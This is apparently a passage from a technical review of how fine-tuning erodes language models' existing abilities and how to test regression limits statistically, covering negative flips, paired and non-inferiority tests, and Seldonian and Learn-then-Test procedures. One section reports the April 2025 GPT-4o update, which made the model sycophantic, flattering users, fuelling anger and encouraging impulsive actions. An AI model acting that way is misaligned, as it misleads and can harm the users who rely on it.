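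Those correlations rest on six runs each and mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and the two supervised methods. KL divergence was less reliable for ranking the supervised methods. When the smaller Llama model learned MMLU, training on its own original answers produced a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points, while training on a larger model's answers produced a higher divergence of 48 but a smaller loss of 28.9 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a case where reinforcement learning preserved more than supervised training despite a larger divergence.

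A developer could therefore use KL divergence on the target task as a warning during training, but a threshold chosen for one task may be far too loose or too strict for another.

### Supervised training with better settings

Differences in training settings explain part of the gap in forgetting between supervised and reinforcement learning. The main comparison in *Retaining by Doing* used one learning rate for each model. In a side test, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same target score even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues lowered both the learning rate and the batch size, which allowed more and smaller steps within two passes. In the four cases they reran, these changes cut supervised training's losses on other tests from 21 to 33 points to at most 3.9. Reinforcement learning still retained more on a 1-billion-parameter model, losing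 0.3 points or less, while retuned supervised training lost 2.7 and 3.9.

This criticism applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried five learning rates and four batch sizes for supervised training and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun that study, but they did rerun a later one led by Shenfeld and had difficulty reproducing the amount of forgetting it reported for supervised training. Training on the model's own answers probably makes it easier to find settings that preserve old abilities, but it isn't the only way to preserve them.

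Lower learning rates do not always preserve old abilities better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes supervised training of Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples. After one pass, the model's instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, it fell to 40.5%, and a second pass raised it only to 41.6%. The lower rate also produced a smaller gain on the AIME24 mathematics competition. Developers therefore have to test both learning and retention at each rate.

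### Changing which weights training updates

Another way to reduce forgetting is to store new information in weights that the old abilities rarely use. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues did this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 adjustable numbers. For each token, the model looks up a small number of slots and combines their contents.

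Updating every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of those slots support grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore ranks the slots by how specific they are to the new material. For each slot, the score is

(share of this batch's lookups) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)],

where B is the number of background batches of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. They used 1,000 background batches. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups but appears in every background batch scores zero. One that receives only 0.1% but appears in just nine background batches scores 0.0046, so it ranks higher. Training updates only the top-ranked slots and freezes everything else.

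In a test of sparse memory updates, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with the sparse method updating 500 memory slots at each step. Forgetting was measured on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. At the same level of learning, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory updates. The starting score was low, at about 0.14 out of 1 for fully fine-tuned models that had barely learned anything, so an 89% fall is a drop of only about 0.12.

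LoRA also trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so training fewer weights was not enough to prevent the damage. Ranking slots only by how often the new facts used them led to more forgetting, especially with few slots. Across a range of settings, sparse updates gave better combinations of learning and retention than LoRA or full fine-tuning.

The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the model with memory layers started with a higher score and was trained with plain gradient descent, while the others were trained with AdamW. But sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used AdamW. Full fine-tuning and LoRA caused less forgetting with plain gradient descent than with AdamW, but the models also learned fewer facts.

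Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, including in a second experiment with Wikipedia documents, and their model was pretrained with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models. It reports minimal forgetting while the models relearned facts, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged mathematical reasoning. It is still unknown whether the method can teach a complex skill such as programming.

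### Setting a tolerance

The loss of old abilities in one ordinary run is a poor guide to how much loss to tolerate, because better settings may avoid most of it. A developer can reasonably start with a tolerance just large enough to cover test noise, then try smaller steps, self-generated replay and training on the model's own answers before loosening it. If none of these works, as may happen with the bar exam, the developer has better grounds for accepting a larger loss.

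Repeating a run with several strengths of KL penalty can help show whether learning the new domain really conflicts with keeping old abilities. If the gain in the target domain holds up as the penalty increases, a tight limit on losses elsewhere gives up little of that gain. If better retention always reduces the gain, the model may be short of capacity. Small released models are especially worth checking for this, since developers train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

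But a 6-million-parameter model running out of capacity doesn't show when larger models will. Apart from the Verilog experiment, Marek and colleagues mostly used models of up to 46 million parameters. They judged forgetting mainly by the average loss on old text, which can stay level while a particular skill gets worse. Larger models can forget too. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in supervised chemistry training of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

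In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, retention under reinforcement learning fell at first and then recovered, while under supervised training it kept falling. The comparison therefore depends on when training stops, and a short run can overstate the lasting loss from reinforcement learning and understate the loss from supervised training. In the simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from what the model already did.

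Most of these experiments added one new task, but a developer may update the same model many times. Each update can use up some of the model's spare capacity, so a tolerance that doesn't limit learning at the first update may severely restrict it by the tenth.

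## Regressions in released models, and tests that could bound them

A company that replaces a released model with a new version has often changed the training data, architecture and fine-tuning at once. The new version usually scores higher on average but gets some questions wrong that the old one got right. Researchers have measured how often this happens in open models, and a failure at OpenAI shows how a damaging change can get through a release process.

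### Flips between versions

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) counted negative flips (right answers that became wrong) between versions of Llama, Vicuna and Phi, all now old models. They trained a LoRA adapter for each version on each task, using the same data and settings, and compared the old and new adapted models item by item. They report negative flip rates above 60% for some updates.

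The highest negative-flip rates probably come from summarising dialogues. For the four updates with published tables, the rates are 33% to 55% on summaries but 2% to 12% on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. A summary counted as a negative flip if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human summary, fell by any amount. If two equally good models write different summaries, about half of the new ones will score lower. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, 49% of summaries scored lower, while the average score barely changed.

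Echterhoff and colleagues also found more negative flips when the overall gain was small. The table shows this for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with figures in per cent. The last column gives negative flips as a share of the questions the old model got right, instead of all questions.

| Update | Accuracy | Flips, of all questions | Flips, of old right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 → 1.5 | 26.7 → 29.9 | 11.6 | 43 |
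| Llama 1 → 2 | 24.5 → 33.1 | 8.5 | 35 |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | 30.0 → 48.2 | 5.9 | 20 |
| Phi 1 → 1.5 | 3.4 → 30.0 | 2.0 | 59 |

The last update had the largest gain. It also had the fewest flips, but only because Phi 1 had answered so few questions correctly. More than half of those correct answers became wrong after the update. A developer who sets a limit on flips therefore has to specify whether it is a share of all questions or of the questions the old model answered correctly.

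To reduce flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new adapter further. They trained it to match the new model's probabilities where it predicted the right next token, and the old model's probabilities everywhere else. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the negative flip rate on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which accounts for part of the reduction. The share of the new model's errors that the old model had not made fell less sharply, from 38% to 30%. The method made almost no difference for the Phi models on the same test.

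These comparisons can't show what caused the flips. Llama 2, for example, had more training data and a longer context than Llama 1, and each adapter was trained from a different starting point. Echterhoff and colleagues don't report a flip rate for training the same adapter twice on the same base model, although Xie and colleagues had shown that a new random seed alone can cause flips.

### Predicting which answers will regress

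In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied more recent models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared five pairs of successive versions on six tests, and treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and 3, separately because of the large gap in ability. The table shows four of the pairs. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in points, then the percentage of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong.

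| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | +2.1, 29.3 | −0.6, 29.1 | +1.8, 28.3 | +14.2, 24.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1, 2.6 | +4.8, 8.1 | +12.7, 23.6 | +35.6, 4.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5, 5.2 | +23.6, 20.0 | +1.8, 55.2 | +32.0, 17.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8, 13.5 | +2.2, 10.1 | +9.4, 14.0 | +15.0, 12.9 |

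A large overall gain did not guarantee that few correct answers became wrong. Llama 3.1 gained 23.6 points on MATH but failed a fifth of the problems its predecessor had answered correctly.

Sheng and Lu then tested whether measurable signals could predict the flips. They used the new model's confidence in its answer as a baseline. They added one signal at a time, such as the KL divergence between the two versions' token probabilities or the change in the likelihood of a given answer, and checked whether predictions improved on questions not used for fitting. They scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen question that didn't flip, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

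On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and most other signals added little. On MATH, confidence alone scored only 0.57 to 0.68, and adding KL divergence or the change in likelihood raised the score by 0.06 to 0.09 for three of the five pairs. Those two signals also helped most often on programming, but they made predictions worse for some pairs. No signal was best in every case, and combining several was rarely better than using the best one.

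On multiple-choice questions, the divergence between the two versions' answer probabilities predicted flips nearly perfectly, but this apparent exception is almost circular. The test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, where any change of answer is a negative flip. Over all questions, the prediction score for divergence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, and the score for confidence fell to around 0.6.

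A developer could use such a signal to send risky questions back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried sending back 10% of questions in three cases. The signals that compared versions caught 27% to 31% of the negative flips, but some of the new model's improvements were also lost. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, stayed level in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The case where accuracy rose had only 17 negative flips to catch, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results.

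A signal that predicts flips may not cause them. Low confidence, for example, may only mark questions that either version could get wrong. To find the cause, researchers would have to start from the same weights, change one part of the training at a time and repeat each run with several seeds.

### Flips that come from measurement

Some flips occur without any change to the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, always choosing the most likely token. Answers to 1.3% of about 25,000 questions flipped between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised this to 2.4–2.8%, while overall accuracy moved by less than 0.2 points. The cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers and can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally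 likely.

Sampling several answers per question makes the measurements less noisy. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, with 15.3% of questions improving and 12.7% getting worse. Qwen 3's losses were mostly in law and Llama 3.1's were mostly in physics, so a limit on the overall average would have missed both.

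For the Llama update, Cacioli compared this method with the usual single answer per question. Of the questions whose mark changed under the single-answer method, 25% showed no reliable change over ten answers. Of all the questions that did change reliably over ten answers, the single-answer method missed 42%. These percentages are rough because a difference of only two right answers in ten counted as reliable, and two versions that each have a 50% chance of answering correctly would differ by at least that much about half the time.

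### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the aim was to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

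OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

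| Check before release | Result or role |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety tests, which could block a release | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

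OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made any of that work a condition of release. It released the model because the quantitative results were favourable, despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to add tests for sycophancy, and said that problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality could now block a release even when the evidence was qualitative.

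Neither account gives figures for how much more sycophantic the model became, and the explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own. Even so, the case illustrates that every method for constrained fine-tuning limits only what someone measures. If sycophancy had been measured and limited, the multiplier on that limit would have risen as the new reward signal pushed the model towards flattery. A developer who didn't measure it could have strictly limited losses on every existing test and still released the same model, and adding more questions of the same kinds would not have helped.

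### Testing whether a limit was kept

Even when a developer measures a capability, a score within the tolerance doesn't prove that the decline stayed within the limit, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Certified weight regions can guarantee before training that the limit will hold, but only for small classifiers, so language models have to be tested after training.

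Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions. The new one gets 50 wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong. If b is the number lost, c the number gained and N the total, the drop in accuracy is

d = (b − c)/N = 2 points,

and the variance formula derived by Kübler and colleagues gives a standard error of

√{[(b + c)/N − d²]/N} = √{(0.08 − 0.0004)/1,000} = 0.9 points.

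The one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is 2 + 1.645 × 0.9, or about 3.5 points. The true drop could plausibly be that large, so these results don't show that the model is within a 2-point tolerance.

Comparing the versions question by question makes the estimate much more precise. If the old model's accuracy was 80% and the two versions had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the upper bound 5.0 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test needed fewer questions than the unpaired formula for every pair, by a median factor of 2.15.

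The test that Kübler and colleagues propose is designed to detect whether a model has got worse, starting from the assumption that it has not. If accuracy were unchanged, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 50 or more losses among 80 flips would occur less than 2% of the time, so the model has probably got worse. A developer who wants to show that a limit held needs a non-inferiority test instead. This starts from the assumption that the loss exceeds the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data make that unlikely. In practice, the upper bound on the loss has to be at or below the tolerance.

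A model can pass either test and fail the other. If a model loses 5 correct answers and gains 3 on 100 questions, the first test would not detect a drop, although the true drop could be more than 6 points. Kübler and colleagues found that storing some of a Llama model's intermediate values at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions. This drop was almost certainly not noise, but its upper bound is only 1.1 points, so the model would still have met a 2-point limit.

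| Questions | Lost | Gained | Drop | Upper bound | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 6.6 | Not established |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Not established |
| 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Not established |
| 1,000 | 40 | 35 | 0.5 | 1.9 | Established |

Adding test questions doesn't help a model pass if its true loss equals the tolerance, so training has to aim for a smaller loss than the release test allows. Suppose the test allows a 2-point loss in accuracy and 8% of answers flip between right and wrong. If accuracy has not really changed, about 1,200 questions give an 80% chance of passing. If the true loss is 1 point, the same chance requires about 4,900 questions.

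### Many capabilities at once

Suppose a developer checks 20 undamaged capabilities with independent tests, each of which has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If a single alarm blocks the release, most harmless updates will fail. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each test then uses a 0.25% significance level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes real damage harder to detect.

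Kübler and colleagues offer three less blunt ways to combine results. A pooled test adds up the losses and gains from every benchmark, and works best when damage is widespread. A maximum-drop test takes the most significant drop on any one benchmark and calculates how often chance would produce a drop that significant on at least one of them. Fisher's method combines the results of separate tests on each benchmark, and is a compromise between the other two. For one compressed Llama model, the pooled test found nothing unusual (p = 0.21), while the maximum-drop test gave p = 0.014 and Fisher's method p = 0.013. This might reflect a localised loss, or a false alarm, since they tested many variants.

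Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the developer approves a model only when it passes all 20, because a model that breaks any limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test. But acceptable models can also fail. If an acceptable model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all 20 only about 1% of the time. A developer with many separate limits therefore needs large test sets, wider tolerances or fewer limits.

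### Why the selected model looks better than it is

Testing many candidates on the same validation questions also tends to make the best one look better than it is. Suppose 20 fine-tuned models all have a true loss of 3 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.9. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to lose about 1.3 points on average, and there is a 94% chance that at least one will appear to be within a 2-point tolerance. On new questions, the selected model's measured loss would average 3 points.

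When a developer picks the candidate model with the highest validation score, that score tends to overstate how well the model will do on new questions, because the model was picked partly for its luck on the validation questions. The overstatement is smaller when the candidates are similar, because they tend to get the same questions right, and larger when there are more of them. It also arises without a formal search, whenever someone looks at the validation score, changes a setting and tries again.

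### Returning no solution

The simplest remedy is to keep some questions entirely out of training and selection. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this into a general framework. They call its algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a quantity g that is positive when the model misbehaves, and a probability δ of failure that they will accept. The algorithm must then satisfy

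Pr(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A common design has three steps:

1. Split the data into a selection set and a safety set.
2. Use only the selection set to train and choose one candidate.
3. Calculate an upper bound on g from the safety set, at confidence 1 − δ. If it is zero or less, return the candidate, and otherwise return "no solution found".

To limit a loss of accuracy, a developer would define g as the loss minus the tolerance. The candidate that lost 50 answers and gained 30 would fail, and the one that lost 40 and gained 35 would pass. If a candidate fails, the developer can keep the old model.

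The University of Massachusetts page *AI Safety* gives an example in which three standard algorithms used records of 43,303 students to predict grades from entrance exams. Their average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. A Seldonian algorithm, required to keep this difference within 0.05 with 95% confidence, did so and always found a solution. It might have found none if there had been little data or if its requirements had conflicted.

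Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the design to language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They maximised a learned helpfulness score while limiting a learned harm score. Repeated checks on the selection data lead to overconfidence, so they made the limit stricter in training than in the final test by adding a multiple of the harm score's standard deviation to its average. This makes the candidate more likely to pass. Their guarantee covers the average harm score on prompts like those in the safety set, so its usefulness depends on how well that score reflects real harm.

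The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad model, not the share of returned models that are bad. If every candidate a developer produces breaks the limit, about one in 20 might still pass at δ = 5%, and all of those would be bad. The safety set can also be used only once, because a developer who retrains after each failure and retests on the same questions is using them to select a model. Even with fresh questions every time, the chance that at least one of ten bad candidates passes could be as high as 40%.

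### Choosing among candidates that pass

A developer with 20 candidates can test them all using the procedure in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each candidate, the procedure calculates a p-value, the highest probability of a result at least this good if the candidate's true risk exceeded the limit α. It then corrects for the number of tests, so that the chance of approving any bad candidate stays below δ. This guarantee covers all the approved candidates at once, so the developer may choose freely among them, including by their target scores on the same data.

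For a rate such as negative flips, one simple p-value, set out in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022), is

p = exp(−2m(α − r)²),

where r is the measured rate on m questions and r is below α. With a limit of 5% and a measured rate of 2%, p is 0.17 for 1,000 questions and 0.0007 for 4,000. With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, so only the larger test would approve the model. This formula is very cautious, though. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, an exact binomial calculation gives a p-value below 0.00001 with just 1,000 questions.

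Testing more candidates makes each one harder to approve. The model that lost 40 answers and gained 35 has a p-value of about 0.04 against a 2-point limit, which is low enough to pass if it is the only candidate but not if it is one of 20. With 20 candidates, it would need about 2,600 questions to pass at the same rates of loss and gain.

If the developer can rank the candidates from safest to riskiest in advance, fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem by testing each one at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure. Suppose the candidates are one fine-tuning update scaled to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.2. The first two pass at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125, while the first three pass under fixed-sequence testing. Any order is valid if the developer sets it without looking at the test data, but a poor order can end the search early, and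 no candidate in this example would pass if the full update came first.

The method extends to several limits by giving each candidate the largest of its p-values, so a candidate passes only if the evidence is strong enough for every limit. If none passes, the procedure approves no candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this to control two error rates of an image classifier at once, with δ set to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, one version of the procedure broke a limit 10% of the time, the permitted rate. They tested the method on image and tabular medical data, mostly by adjusting thresholds on a finished model, but the argument also holds for separately fine-tuned language models if none of them was trained on the test questions.
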